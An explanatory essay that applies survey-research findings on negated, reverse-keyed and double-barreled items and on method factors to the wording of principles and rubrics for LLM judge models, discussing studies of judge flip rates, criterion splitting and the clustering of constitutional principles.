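Weijters and colleagues tested these ideas on 306 British adults with four statements about self-esteem, two of them reversed. Some people saw the statements in alternating order, some saw the reversed ones after a block of four in the other direction (or the other way round), and some saw all four spread among unrelated statements. The researchers measured acquiescence separately, using 48 statements on unrelated subjects, such as "Fashion is irrelevant". Acquiescence contributed equally to inconsistent answers in all three arrangements. The inconsistency it could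 not explain had a variance of 0.10 when the statements were spread out, 0.17 when they alternated, and 0.37 when they came in blocks. Carelessness would produce this pattern, but the study did not measure carelessness directly and simply attributed the remainder to it. When a reversed statement came first, answers moved about 0.3 points towards lower self-esteem on a seven-point scale, as confirmation bias predicts. This shift did not depend on the arrangement, although the researchers had expected it mainly when the statements were grouped.

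In their literature review, Elek and colleagues cite evidence that people find negated statements more demanding, have more trouble disagreeing with them, and look back at them more often. A natural way to respond to "I do not like being the center of attention" is to set the "not" aside, decide whether one likes being the center of attention, and then reverse the answer. A respondent who enjoys attention can get as far as "yes", forget to reverse it, and mistakenly agree with the statement.

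Elek and colleagues acknowledge that most of their linguistic explanations still need testing. The practical advice they collected also conflicts. Some researchers would avoid reverse-keyed items altogether, some would avoid only negations, and some recommend using antonyms with care.

All three mechanisms have possible counterparts in a judge model. A rubric with nine merits followed by one fault resembles the block arrangement, but only if the judge receives all the criteria in one request. The criterion "The response is rude" might lead a judge to look for rudeness. A judge that writes out its reasoning might answer the question without the "not" and then fail to reverse the answer.

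### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941 Donald Rugg compared two survey questions, which Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* reprints. One asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other asked whether it should forbid them. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports that 75% of respondents opposed the speeches when the question used "allow", but only 54% did when it used "forbid". Not allowing the speeches would have the same effect in law as forbidding them, yet the results differed by 21 percentage points.

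Later studies by Schuman and Presser, Hippler and Schwarz, and Holleman found the same asymmetry. Rugg argued that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Holleman (1999) ran two experiments, on environmental issues and on ethnic groups, to test whether the verb changes the attitude people bring to mind or only how they turn it into an answer. Chessa and Holleman later argued that answering yes to "forbid" requires a stronger opinion. A person who mildly dislikes something can decline to allow it, but wants more reasons before agreeing to a ban.

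Neither question contains a "not", so misreading a negation cannot explain the result. The asymmetry comes from two verbs that seem to be exact opposites but aren't. A developer using a judge to screen responses could face the same choice of verbs, asking either whether to allow a response or whether to block it. If models have picked up the human threshold, asking whether to block would let more borderline responses through.

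*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) comes fairly close to testing this on models, with "should" and "should not" in place of the two verbs. The audit tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether a poor repairman should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. Each model had to agree or disagree with a proposal that he should rob the store or a proposal that he should not. The researchers counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the action.

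| Models | Apparent support, "should" | Apparent support, "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 small open models | 24% | 77% |
| 8 US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| 4 models from Chinese developers | 37% | 21% |

The small models' 77% means only that they agreed with "should not" 23% of the time, about as often as they agreed with "should". They rejected roughly three quarters of all proposals. Elkins and Chun call this negation-blindness, but a general habit of disagreeing would produce the same numbers.

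Human coders then read 198 of the responses and found that 38% of the apparent endorsements were not endorsements. In most of these, the model's own reasoning opposed the action. The verdict and the reasoning conflicted in 32% of the small models' responses, compared with 3% to 5% for the others. By the human coding, support across all the models was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not", a far smaller shift than the small models' raw answers suggested. The models had to give their verdict before their reasons, which probably made conflicts between the two more common. With reasoning switched on, Grok 4.1's answers varied less than half as much across wordings as they did without it.

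### One requirement in four forms

Moral dilemmas have no written criterion and no response to grade. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) is the closest test of negation in judging. Han and Kim changed the grammar of criteria while keeping their meaning and checked whether the verdict stayed the same, whereas Bagaria and colleagues had reversed the meaning and checked whether the verdict changed.

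They used 12 criteria for a counselor in a support conversation and put each into four forms. In shortened wording, the criterion about closing summaries looked like this:

| Form | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Affirmative | The counselor summarizes the conversation in the final turn. |
| Negated | The counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing the conversation. |
| Conditional | If the client has not said that no summary is needed, the counselor summarizes the conversation. |
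| Exception | The counselor summarizes the conversation. This does not apply if the client said no summary was needed. |

The affirmative and negated forms are meant to be equivalent, and so are the conditional and exception forms. All four are forward-keyed, so the design tests grammar without also varying scoring direction. Each criterion had an English and a Korean version. Six inexpensive models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged 60 natural conversations translated into Korean and 144 short constructed ones. For each criterion they answered "met", "violated" or "not applicable".

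Han and Kim measured agreement between models from different companies with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. For the Korean versions of the conversations it came out as follows:

| Conversations | Language of criteria | Affirmative | Negated | Conditional | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | English | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
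| Natural | Korean | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Constructed | English | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Constructed | Korean | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Models agreed most on affirmative criteria everywhere. The odds that two models disagreed were 5.6 times as high on the other three forms combined as on the affirmative form. For example, if two models disagreed on 5% of affirmative criteria, they would disagree on about 23% of the rest. Models from the same company agreed no more than models from different companies did.

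The flip rate compares a model with itself, so unlike disagreement between models, it can't be explained by one model being worse than another. On average, a model changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated forms in 12.1% of cases with English criteria and 14.1% with Korean ones. The rates were 11.0% and 14.9% between the conditional and exception forms.

One of the flips looks just like the human error with "I do not like being the center of attention". In a constructed conversation, the counselor's last turn summarized what the two had discussed. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the criterion as met in both English forms and in the Korean affirmative form. In the Korean negated form it answered "violated", on the grounds that the counselor did summarize. It had read the conversation correctly but inverted the rule, so checking only its facts would have missed the error. On this criterion,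 a model's verdict flipped in Korean but not in English in 25 cases, and in 23 of them the verdict on the Korean negated form differed from the other three.

Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model included for reference, was much more consistent. On the constructed conversations, its verdict flipped between the affirmative and negated forms in 3.5% of cases with Korean criteria and never with English ones. Its rates for the conditional and exception forms were 0% and 2.2%. Unlike the other six models, it could not be run with reasoning switched off, so either its size or its reasoning might explain the difference. In about 2% of these cases it hit its output limit and returned no verdict, which could have hidden a few flips.

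### How much of this is negation?

All 12 negated criteria in Han and Kim's full list are double negatives of the form "does not … without …", which are harder than an ordinary prohibition. The design required this, because a single "not" would reverse the meaning of a requirement and a second negative is needed to restore it. But a developer is more likely to write a criterion with one negation, such as "The response does not reveal the user's address". The study has no criterion of that kind, so its figures probably overstate the trouble that a single "not" would cause.

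Some of the pairs are not quite equivalent either. Seven of the negated criteria require that the counselor "does not end the conversation without" doing something. If the client has the last word, a literal reader could say that the counselor never ended the conversation and so met the requirement by default. Four others concern what must accompany advice, medical or legal information, or reassurance. When the counselor offers none of these, a judge may mark one form "not applicable" and the other "met". The flip rates count any difference between the three verdicts, so these differences count as much as those caused by a judge reading a rule backwards.

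The odds ratio of 5.6 reflects more than negation, because the conditional and exception forms contain a "not" but also add a second fact for the judge to check. In a quarter of the constructed conversations, the client only hinted at the exception. In those, the share of verdicts that followed the literal wording ranged from 43% to 92% between models, which is a difference of interpretation rather than grammar. With English criteria and constructed conversations, the conditional and exception forms produced less agreement than the double negatives did.

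Random variation accounts for some of the flips as well. Judge models sometimes change their verdict when they receive an identical request, just as the typos in the study by Tjuatja and colleagues changed answers without changing the question. Han and Kim repeated some of their requests and reported each model's consistency as another kappa, κ. If a model used two verdicts equally often, two identical requests would get different verdicts in (1 − κ)/2 of cases. That gives a rough baseline for the flip rates on the constructed conversations, which here combine both pairs of equivalent forms:

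| Judge model | Identical requests (estimate) | Equivalent forms, English | Equivalent forms, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 10.1% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7% | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 13% | 9.7% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2% | 2.8% | 8.3% |

With English criteria, three of the six models changed their verdicts hardly more often after a rewording than they would have after a repetition of the same request. With Korean criteria, all six changed them about two to four times as often after a rewording as they would have after a repetition. The estimated rate for repetition may be too high for English, because each model has a single consistency figure covering both languages. Even so, the evidence that rewording a criterion in equivalent grammar changes verdicts is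 much better for Korean than for English. Han and Kim repeated requests only for constructed conversations, so the same comparison is not possible for the natural ones, which supply five sixths of the pairs behind the 12–14% averages.

Even in Korean, negation reduced agreement much more for some criteria than for others. On the constructed conversations, agreement on negated criteria was close to zero for the closing summary and for recommending professional help, and much reduced for three more criteria. For the other seven, agreement differed little between English and Korean. Each figure is based on only 12 conversations.

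Another reason for doubt is that Claude wrote all the criteria and constructed conversations, translated the natural ones, and checked the translations, and nobody reviewed its work before the experiment. Two of the six judges were Claude models, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest flip rate in Korean, perhaps because a related model had written the text. When two models translated the criteria back as a check, GPT-5.4 nano got three wrong, all of them negated. The study also had no human labels, so it cannot show which verdict in a flip was right or how often a judge was wrong on both forms.

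Two simple remedies helped but did not solve the problem. Giving the judge one example of a conversation that satisfies the criterion and one that violates it raised agreement on negated criteria from 0.78 to 0.85 in English and from 0.51 to 0.56 in Korean. Having the judge write a one-sentence reason before its verdict also raised agreement in both languages.

### Prohibitions as instructions

Developers often advise one another to tell a model what to do instead of what not to do, but prohibitions are still common. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts in program code, found at least one negative instruction in about 31% of them. The evidence that models handle such instructions badly is mixed, and it concerns models writing responses rather than judging them.

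In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models played the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. Models that were not told the forbidden words produced an acceptable description only 25% to 34% of the time. Models given the list did far better, and even gpt-oss-20b with its reasoning switched off, which lowered its score, reached 72%.

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests that "use X" is easier for a model to follow than "do not use Y". But its main measurement is a gap of 9.3 percentage points between instructions that go against a model's usual way of writing code and instructions that fit it. Prohibitions tend to go against a model's habits, since there is little reason to forbid what it wouldn't do anyway. So the gap may reflect the strength of the habit rather than the negative wording.

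A model writing text can also understand a prohibition and still break it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) distinguishes understanding a ban from obeying it, noting that a forbidden word can become less likely, a sign that the model has registered the ban, and still appear. A model acting as judge only has to detect the word, so a model that often breaks a rule may still be good at judging whether a text follows it. If a principle serves as both an instruction and a criterion, a developer would have to test the two uses separately.

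The missing experiment on judging would be small. It would compare plain prohibitions, such as "does not reveal the user's address", with affirmative versions, such as "keeps the user's address private", on responses that people have already labelled, and repeat every request to measure the noise. Until someone runs it, developers have good reason to rewrite double negatives, especially in Korean, but little reason to rewrite a prohibition that already expresses exactly what they mean.

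## What happens when one principle asks for two things?

A double-barreled item, such as "My doctor is friendly and competent," asks about two or more things but allows only one answer. A patient whose doctor is friendly but incompetent has no good answer, and a researcher who reads "disagree" can't tell which half the patient disagrees with.

AI principles can also combine two or more requirements. Bai and colleagues asked their judge for the response that is "the most helpful, honest, and harmless". A principle in *Reflect* calls for answers that are both concise and direct.

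### What double-barreled items do to survey answers

Survey textbooks have warned against double-barreled items for over half a century, with little evidence. In *Response Latency as a Signal to Question Problems in Survey Research*, Bassili and Scott (1996) found that people took longer to answer these items than nearly identical questions that asked about only one thing. People may have taken longer because they noticed the two parts and had to reconcile them.

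Menold (2020), in *Double Barreled Questions*, found no such delay. In two randomized experiments, people answered either double-barreled questions or versions that kept only one of the two parts. The double-barreled questions took the same time or less. But average answers differed between versions, and at least one single-part version was more valid. Menold concluded that people may answer one part and disregard the other, which would explain both the speed and the loss of validity.

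The main evidence on the other side comes from *Don’t Keep It Too Simple*, which compared two versions of a 60-item personality questionnaire among 2,234 people in the United States and Britain. Experts had cut each of 29 items down to a single part and put another 26 into plainer language. The simplified version was no better, with an average internal consistency of 0.85 compared with 0.86 for the original, and both were about equally related to life satisfaction, health and income. The original items also fitted the intended trait structure better. Results were much the same among the 564 less educated respondents, who should have gained the most from simpler items.

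The experts changed the language as well as the number of parts, so the study didn't test the effect of double-barreling alone. It had also excluded about a fifth of the original respondents for failing quality checks, and two-part items may mislead careless readers most. But the result makes sense given the items. Shortening "Can be cold and uncaring" to "Can be cold" removed the adjective that clarified "cold", so the item could also describe someone who is merely reserved.

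Most of the double-barreled items in that questionnaire joined similar ideas. If an item asks about warmth and caring, one answer usually fits both halves because few people are cold but caring. "Friendly and competent" is a worse item because many doctors are only one of the two. The study suggests that earlier experiments disagree partly because their double-barreled items varied so much in how similar the parts were.

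### The judge has to choose a rule

Suppose a developer tells a judge model to "choose the more honest and more helpful response". On scales from 1 to 5, response A scores 5 for honesty and 2 for helpfulness, while response B scores 3 and 4. Neither response is both more honest and more helpful, so the principle, read literally, picks neither. The judge still has to answer A or B, and its choice depends on how it combines the two qualities:

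| Rule | Response A | Response B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.5 | 3.5 | Tie |
| Honesty 0.6, helpfulness 0.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | A |
| At least 3 on both | Fails on helpfulness | Passes | B |
| Honesty first, helpfulness only to break ties | 5 | 3 | A |

If honesty has weight w and helpfulness has weight 1 − w, A scores 2 + 3w and B scores 4 − w, so A wins whenever w is above 0.5. Two judges that gave honesty 49% and 51% of the weight would prefer different responses, even if they agreed on every fact about them. The principle doesn't specify which rule to use, so the judge has to choose one.

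A single judge may apply the same rule to every pair, and the model trained on its labels would learn a trade-off between honesty and helpfulness that the developer never chose. Recording the judge's probabilities, as Bai and colleagues did, doesn't reveal the rule, because a label of 50% could mean that two responses were equally good in every way, or that one was much more honest and the other much more helpful.

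The choice of rule matters only when the two qualities conflict. If one response is better on both, every rule in the table picks it or, at worst, fails to separate the two responses. This is probably why survey questions with similar parts do little harm, and principles with similar parts should do little harm too. A judge applying "clear and easy to follow" will rarely have to choose between the two qualities, but a judge applying "honest and helpful" will, and the response pairs that force this choice are likely to be the ones where the developer most wanted guidance.

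If judges use different rules, they should agree more about single qualities than about which response is better overall. The evidence is indirect and rather weak. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 19 judge models on their overall preferences and on 87 separate attributes. One small judge, R1-7B, agreed with the others on 66.5% of overall preferences and 83.3% of attributes. But the attribute figure counts only comparisons in which both judges settled on a definite direction, about a fifth of the total for that judge. When each judge read each pair just once, average agreement was nearly the same for overall preferences (76.7%) and attributes (76.5%). It was somewhat higher, 81.0%, on the 20 attributes that the judges could assess most consistently. Judges may therefore disagree about the separate qualities nearly as much as about how to weigh them.

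A compound principle can also misrepresent the people who supplied its parts. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project that Huang and colleagues described in a 2024 paper, members of the public suggested guidelines for an AI's behavior and voted on one another's suggestions. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, the researchers then selected guidelines based on the votes, grouped them by hand and rewrote them as principles. Rewriting lets researchers split a statement that contains two ideas, though a vote against such a statement doesn't show which idea people disliked. Grouping can join ideas that people voted on separately. If most voters approve "The AI should be honest" and most approve "The AI should be kind", a principle asking for the more honest and kind response has majority support for each half, but the votes don't show which trade-off between them a majority would support.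 Kyrychenko and colleagues left the rewritten principles out of their own collection and used the public's original statements.

### Splitting a criterion and putting it back together

Guides to writing rubrics usually recommend splitting a criterion that asks for two things. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) has a rule that each criterion should evaluate one aspect, and that most criteria joined by "and" should be split. One of its examples asks whether a response identifies George Washington as the first US president and mentions that he served two terms. The recommended version splits this into two criteria. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, justifies splitting on the grounds that a response should never be both right and wrong under the same criterion.

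Splitting might also make the judge's task easier. Malaquias et al. (2026), in *Prosa*, argue that a judge giving a single overall score has to combine many considerations, which only a strong judge can do reliably. They cite an earlier method that improved judges' accuracy. It repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones, but it also removes overlapping and conflicting criteria, so the improvement may not come from the splitting.

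Huang, Bourgeade and Illina (2026), in *LLM-Based Data Generation and Clinical Skills Evaluation for Low-Resource French OSCEs*, tested splitting more directly. They were building an LLM judge for the practice consultations that French medical students hold with an actor playing the patient. Many of the 179 criteria on the examiners' checklists were compound. One criterion was whether the student had asked about the impact of memory or concentration problems, and some judge models occasionally required the student to ask about both.

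GPT-4o split the compound criteria, a judge model gave a verdict on each part, and a program combined the verdicts using the original "and" or "or". The program therefore applied the same rule as the original criterion, and only the judge's task changed. GPT-4o had also written the dialogues, in an ideal version and a flawed one in which the student often did only half of what a criterion required. The judges' accuracy, without any worked examples in the prompt, was as follows:

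| Judge model | Flawed, whole criteria | Flawed, split criteria | Ideal, whole criteria | Ideal, split criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 89.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 87.7% | 89.9% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 83.2% | 84.9% | 83.8% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.7% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 82.1% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 71.5% | 76.5% | 78.8% | 84.4% |

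Splitting compound principles helped four of the six judges on the flawed dialogues but only two on the ideal ones. This is roughly the pattern to expect if compound wording causes trouble mainly when a response satisfies one part and not the other. Qwen3-32B, which tended to treat "or" as "and", gained the most among the larger models. gpt-oss-20b became too strict when it judged the parts separately, and its accuracy fell.

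Most of these differences are small. Qwen3-32B's gain on the flawed dialogues is 11 more correct verdicts out of 179, and gpt-oss-20b's loss is two. Huang and colleagues ran each configuration once, so random variation could account for several of the changes. But the accuracy figures cover all the criteria, including those with only one part, so they would understate a benefit confined to the compound ones. GPT-4o also produced the answers counted as correct, which the researchers reviewed and sometimes changed, but no clinician confirmed them. The judges are also well behind current models, which may be less likely to confuse "or" with "and".

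### Splitting a criterion and changing the score

Developers often skip the last step of the French method. They split a criterion, divide its points among the parts and add up whatever the response earns. This changes the scoring rule even if the judge never misreads anything. For a criterion worth 6 points with three parts, the possible scores are:

| Parts satisfied | "All of the following" | "At least one of the following" | Three criteria worth 2 points each |
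|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Two | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Three | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Dixit and Hosseini (*Are We Grading Properly?*, 2026) measured how much this matters on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical conversations with 1,135 physician-written criteria. They kept the responses and the judge the same, split every criterion of the two kinds in the table, and divided its points equally among the parts. In the conversations that contained such criteria, splitting the "at least one" kind lowered scores by 8.4 points out of 100 when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the judge, and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 judged the same responses. Splitting the "all of" kind raised scores by 18.9 points. If the judge had only become stricter or more lenient, both kinds of split would have moved scores in the same direction.

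For 52 of the 219 "at least one" criteria that could be examined part by part, the response satisfied exactly one part. All 52 went from full credit to partial credit.

The effect on a whole benchmark was smaller. When the same judge graded six models with every compound criterion split, their scores on HealthBench Professional fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points and their ranking stayed the same. On LiveMedBench, another medical benchmark, scores changed by less than one point. On MentalHealthBench, scores mostly rose, because over half of its "at least one" criteria described faults. A response that contains one of three listed faults loses all the points under the original criterion but only a third after splitting.

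An unchanged ranking is less reassuring for someone training a model than for someone comparing models, because reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt, and the scoring rule can decide which of them earns more. Suppose a criterion asks for at least one suitable painkiller. The original version gives full reward for naming one, while the split version gives more reward for naming three than for naming one, so a model trained on the split version would learn to produce lists. Dixit and Hosseini recommend that benchmark developers split compound requirements into separate items and divide the points among them. That is good advice for many "all of" criteria but bad wherever one of the alternatives is enough. They acknowledge that the original wording may be what its writer intended, and that clinicians would have to decide which scoring is better.

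Developers also can't rely on a model to find the criteria that need splitting. Five judge models flagged between 11.4% and 29.6% of the HealthBench Professional criteria as compound and had low agreement on which criteria had a given fault. Searching for "and" or "or" doesn't work either. About 59% of LiveMedBench's criteria contain such wording, but Dixit and Hosseini estimate that only 7% to 19% combine separate requirements.

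This experiment and the French one show how compound wording affects yes/no criteria, whose parts are mostly facts to check. Neither had a judge choose between two responses, so they don't show how a judge picks a winner when qualities such as honesty and helpfulness conflict.

### What a split principle loses

If the developer in the earlier example splits "the more honest and more helpful response" into one criterion for honesty and another for helpfulness, A and B still tie when the criteria have equal weights. The developer now chooses the rule instead of the judge, which is an improvement because the rule is written down and the same for every pair. But the developer has to choose the weights, and leaving them equal out of habit is as arbitrary as the judge's choice would have been.

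Weights can't express every rule, either. Suppose response A scores 3 for honesty and 3 for helpfulness, B scores 5 and 2, and C scores 2 and 5. Only A meets a rule requiring at least 3 on both. If honesty has weight w and helpfulness has weight 1 − w, the weighted averages are 3 for A, 2 + 3w for B, and 5 − 3w for C. A scores higher than B only if w is below one third, and higher than C only if w is above two thirds. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a developer who wants a minimum standard has to write it as a separate requirement.

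*From Structure to Validity* (2026) has a model split a criterion into parts that can each fail independently, and requires a response to meet every part rather than weighting them. This suits a criterion that means "all of the following". Applied to a general quality such as helpfulness, it would give the same failing result to a response that met four of five parts and one that met none.

Some principles state a relation between two qualities, and splitting the principle loses that relation. "Deliver bad news honestly but kindly" means that the truth should be told kindly. If kindness were a separate criterion, a response that hid the bad news could pass it and collect half the reward. *Reflect*'s principle that answers should be concise unless a longer one is genuinely necessary also describes a trade-off. Splitting it into "is concise" and "is long enough" would push every answer to be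 both shorter and longer, without giving the judge a way to decide the right length.

If "clear and easy to follow" becomes two criteria and each keeps the original weight, clarity counts twice, because the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. *Beyond Fluency* forbids overlapping criteria for this reason.

The separate verdicts may not be independent. People who form a good overall impression of someone tend to rate them highly on every trait, which psychologists call the halo effect, and researchers have reported related effects in judge models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) therefore mainly had its judges assess one criterion per request. This multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria, but the cost rises far less.

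So a developer should split a list of facts that must all be present. A list introduced by "at least one of the following" should stay whole, or the separate verdicts should be recombined with the original "or". Near-synonyms can usually stay together. Where two qualities compete, the principle should state how to decide between them, for example "Choose the more honest response; if they are about equally honest, choose the more helpful one." A longer rule gives the judge more to misapply, as happened with Han and Kim's conditional criteria, and *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made judges agree more with one another but not with people. To check whether the judge follows the rule it was given, a developer can use pairs like A and B, for which the possible rules give different answers.

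## Do principles group by wording rather than by content?

Survey researchers often check whether a questionnaire measures one thing or several by looking at which items people answer alike. Sometimes the reverse-keyed items group together regardless of subject. Such a group is called a method factor because it comes from how items are worded or answered, not from what they measure. A developer who groups principles by the verdicts they produce, perhaps to remove duplicates from a long constitution, could mistake a method factor for a theme.

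### How a response habit becomes a factor

Factor analysis groups survey items by how their answers correlate. Suppose people who agree with "I enjoy parties" also tend to agree with "I talk a lot", while neither answer has much to do with "I pay my bills on time". The analysis would explain the first two items by one unobserved quantity, called a factor, and the third by something else. An item's loading is the strength of its relation to a factor. The researcher reads the items with high loadings and names the factor, for example "sociability". Because the analysis produces only the groups, the researcher can easily choose a wrong name.

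The response equation that separates a trait from a habit of agreeing also shows how that habit can form a group. An answer to a forward-keyed item is θ + b + error, where θ is the trait and b is the respondent's bias towards agreeing. After the researcher flips a reverse-keyed answer, it becomes θ − b − error, because flipping turns extra agreement into a lower score. If θ and b are unrelated across respondents, the variance that two items share depends on their keying. With a variance of 1 for the trait, 0.25 for the bias and 0.75 for the error, each item has a total variance of 2, and the correlations are:

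| Pair of items | Shared variance | In numbers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same keying | Trait variance + bias variance | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 1.25 / 2 = 0.625 |
| Opposite keying, after flipping | Trait variance − bias variance | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.75 / 2 = 0.375 |

All the items measure the same trait, but items with the same keying correlate more strongly with each other. In a scale with three items of each keying, the main factor would account for the variance of 3.375 items, and a second factor, which separates the two keyings, would account for the variance of 1.125 items. A common rule of thumb is to keep every factor that accounts for more variance than one item, so a researcher who followed it would report two traits instead of one.

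The bias produces a method factor only if it varies across the cases in the analysis. If everyone had the same b, it would raise every forward-keyed score and lower every flipped one by the same amount, and all the correlations would be 0.57. A single judge with a constant habit of saying yes therefore produces no method factor, however strong the habit. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) gives an example of how little a constant bias affects correlations. Twelve judge models graded 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges' average scores were 219 points apart, but every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56.

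A single judge could produce a method factor only if its bias changed from response to response, such as by agreeing more readily when a response is vague. Pooling data from several judges could also produce a method factor, since the judges may differ in how readily they agree.

### A few careless respondents are enough

Careless answering, like agreeing too much, can split a scale. Schmitt and Stults (1985), in *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items*, simulated careless respondents, who answer every item the same way without noticing that some are reversed. They used the correlations from three real sets of 30 items to generate answers from 400 artificial respondents for each set. They then reverse-keyed 4, 8 or 12 randomly chosen items and made between 0% and 20% of the respondents careless.

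With no careless respondents, the reversed items were scattered across the factors. With 5%, the items began to cluster, though probably not enough for a researcher to notice. With 10%, they formed a clear factor of their own, and with 15%, all of them loaded on it. The results were similar for all three sets of items.

A group this small has so much influence because its members stand out on every reversed item at once. The simulated respondents averaged 5 out of 7 on ordinary items. On reversed items, after the scores were flipped, attentive respondents also averaged 5, but careless ones averaged 3. In the set where items correlated at only 0.13 on average, if a tenth of respondents were careless, the correlation between two reversed items would rise to about 0.30 and the correlation between a reversed and an ordinary item would fall to about 0.09, ignoring the rounding of answers. Carelessness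 would have had much less effect if the average answer had been near the middle of the scale.

Woods (2006), in *Careless Responding to Reverse-Worded Items*, found nearly the same threshold with confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a grouping the researcher specifies beforehand. If about 10% or more of respondents were careless, researchers would probably reject the correct conclusion that a scale measured one thing. Because both studies are simulations, they show that carelessness can produce method factors but don't show how many real ones it has caused.

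A response on which a judge model misreads several negated criteria together is the equivalent of a careless survey respondent. Misreadings scattered at random would only add error. Misreadings are more likely to occur together if the judge receives the whole rubric in one request, and they would distort the results most where nearly every response passes.

Reversed items can also group separately when nobody makes a mistake. In their conference poster *Why Factor Analyses with Negatively Keyed Items Fail*, Barchard and Russell (2020) point out that disagreement is ambiguous. People who disagree with "I like cats" may dislike cats, be allergic to them or not care, so the strength of their disagreement is a poor measure of any one of these. Barchard and Russell also note that if one item measures only the upper half of a dimension and another only the lower half, the two correlate at −0.467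 rather than −1, even with perfect measurement.

The same thing happens with yes/no criteria. Suppose a third of responses are polite, a third neutral and a third rude, and the judge makes no errors. "The response is polite" and "The response is courteous" correlate at 1, but "The response is polite" and "The response is not rude" correlate at only 0.5, because neutral responses meet the second criterion but not the first. So if the negated criteria form a separate group, a developer can't conclude from this that the judge misread them.

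### The dispute over self-esteem

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether groups of similarly worded items reflect real traits or are artifacts of the wording. The Rosenberg self-esteem scale is the standard example. Half of its ten items express satisfaction with oneself, and the other half express feelings such as uselessness or failure. Factor analyses often separate the two halves. Some researchers interpret them as two traits, roughly self-confidence and self-deprecation, while others think the scale measures one trait and the split comes from a method factor, an effect of how the items are worded.

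The trait interpretation is plausible, since a person can be proud of what they have achieved and still feel useless at times. But one of the three sets of items that Schmitt and Stults used included the Rosenberg scale. Their simulation reversed items at random, so the items' meaning could not have produced the resulting factor. In the British experiment by Weijters and colleagues, inconsistent answers to self-esteem statements were also much more common when statements worded in the same direction were grouped together. Two separate traits should not depend on the order of the questions. Wording therefore probably causes part of the split, though a real difference between traits may also contribute.

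More factor analysis of the same ten items can't show whether they group by wording or by content, because each idea is worded in only one direction. Schmitt and Stults describe an even clearer case from research on stress at work. All eight items for "role conflict" described something stressful, and all six for "role ambiguity" described something comfortable, so any difference between the two scales could come from the subject or from the tone. To find out which, a researcher would have to word each idea both ways.

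### The six groups in C3AI

C3AI, by Kyrychenko and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to group AI principles statistically, and it has the same problem. They wanted to find out which principles were worth including in a constitution before training a model on it.

The researchers collected 495 items from AI research, public consultations and psychology, and cut them to 185. A language model rewrote them all to begin "Choose the response that", and the researchers checked the rewrites by hand and changed 11.5% of them. A small model, Llama-3-8B, then used each principle to choose between two responses in each of 1,800 conversations. Each of the 333,000 verdicts counted as 1 if Llama-3-8B picked the response that people had preferred and 0 otherwise.

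The verdicts matched people's preferences 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The averages for individual principles ranged from 51.1% to 62.5%. The highest was for the principle of choosing the response that "helps the user take care of people they are close to". Probably few of the conversations were about that, since they included Reddit questions on physics and baking. When a principle didn't apply, the judge had to choose on some other basis, and it may have chosen the response that seemed better overall.

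A check of the judge supports the same conclusion. Kyrychenko and colleagues wrote 50 test cases in which one response clearly followed a given principle. The judge picked that response 90.0% of the time when given the right principle, and 77.1% of the time when given a principle written for a different case. They say this is because many principles also applied to the other cases. It could also mean that the intended responses were better in general, so the judge needed little help from the principle to choose them.

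To group the principles, the researchers used exploratory graph analysis, a relative of factor analysis that draws a network of correlated items and looks for clusters. It found six. They gave the clusters names that describe their content, but the clusters follow the source lists remarkably closely:

| Source of the principles | Number | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Public suggestions, the most and least popular | 40 | Harm minimization, reliability, and balance |
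| General human values, from psychology | 10 | Nuance, respect, and general human values |
| Jigsaw's descriptions of civil and toxic comments | 8 | Nuance, respect, and general human values |
| "Good for Humanity" principles | 9 | Human safety and existential risk minimization |
| A questionnaire on specific human values | 57 | Diverse principles |
| Anthropic's constitution | 58 | Mostly "AI neutrality, content caution, and cultural sensitivity" or "Ethics, freedoms, and rights" |

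The 57 questionnaire principles form one cluster even though they concern nature, wealth, tradition, national defence and having fun. Sentences with the same meaning can be in different clusters. In Anthropic's constitution, the preferred response is the one that "presents less of an overall threat to humanity", and in the "Good for Humanity" list it is the one that "indicates less of an overall threat to humanity". The two differ by one verb, but the first is in the cluster on neutrality and caution and the second is in the cluster on human safety.

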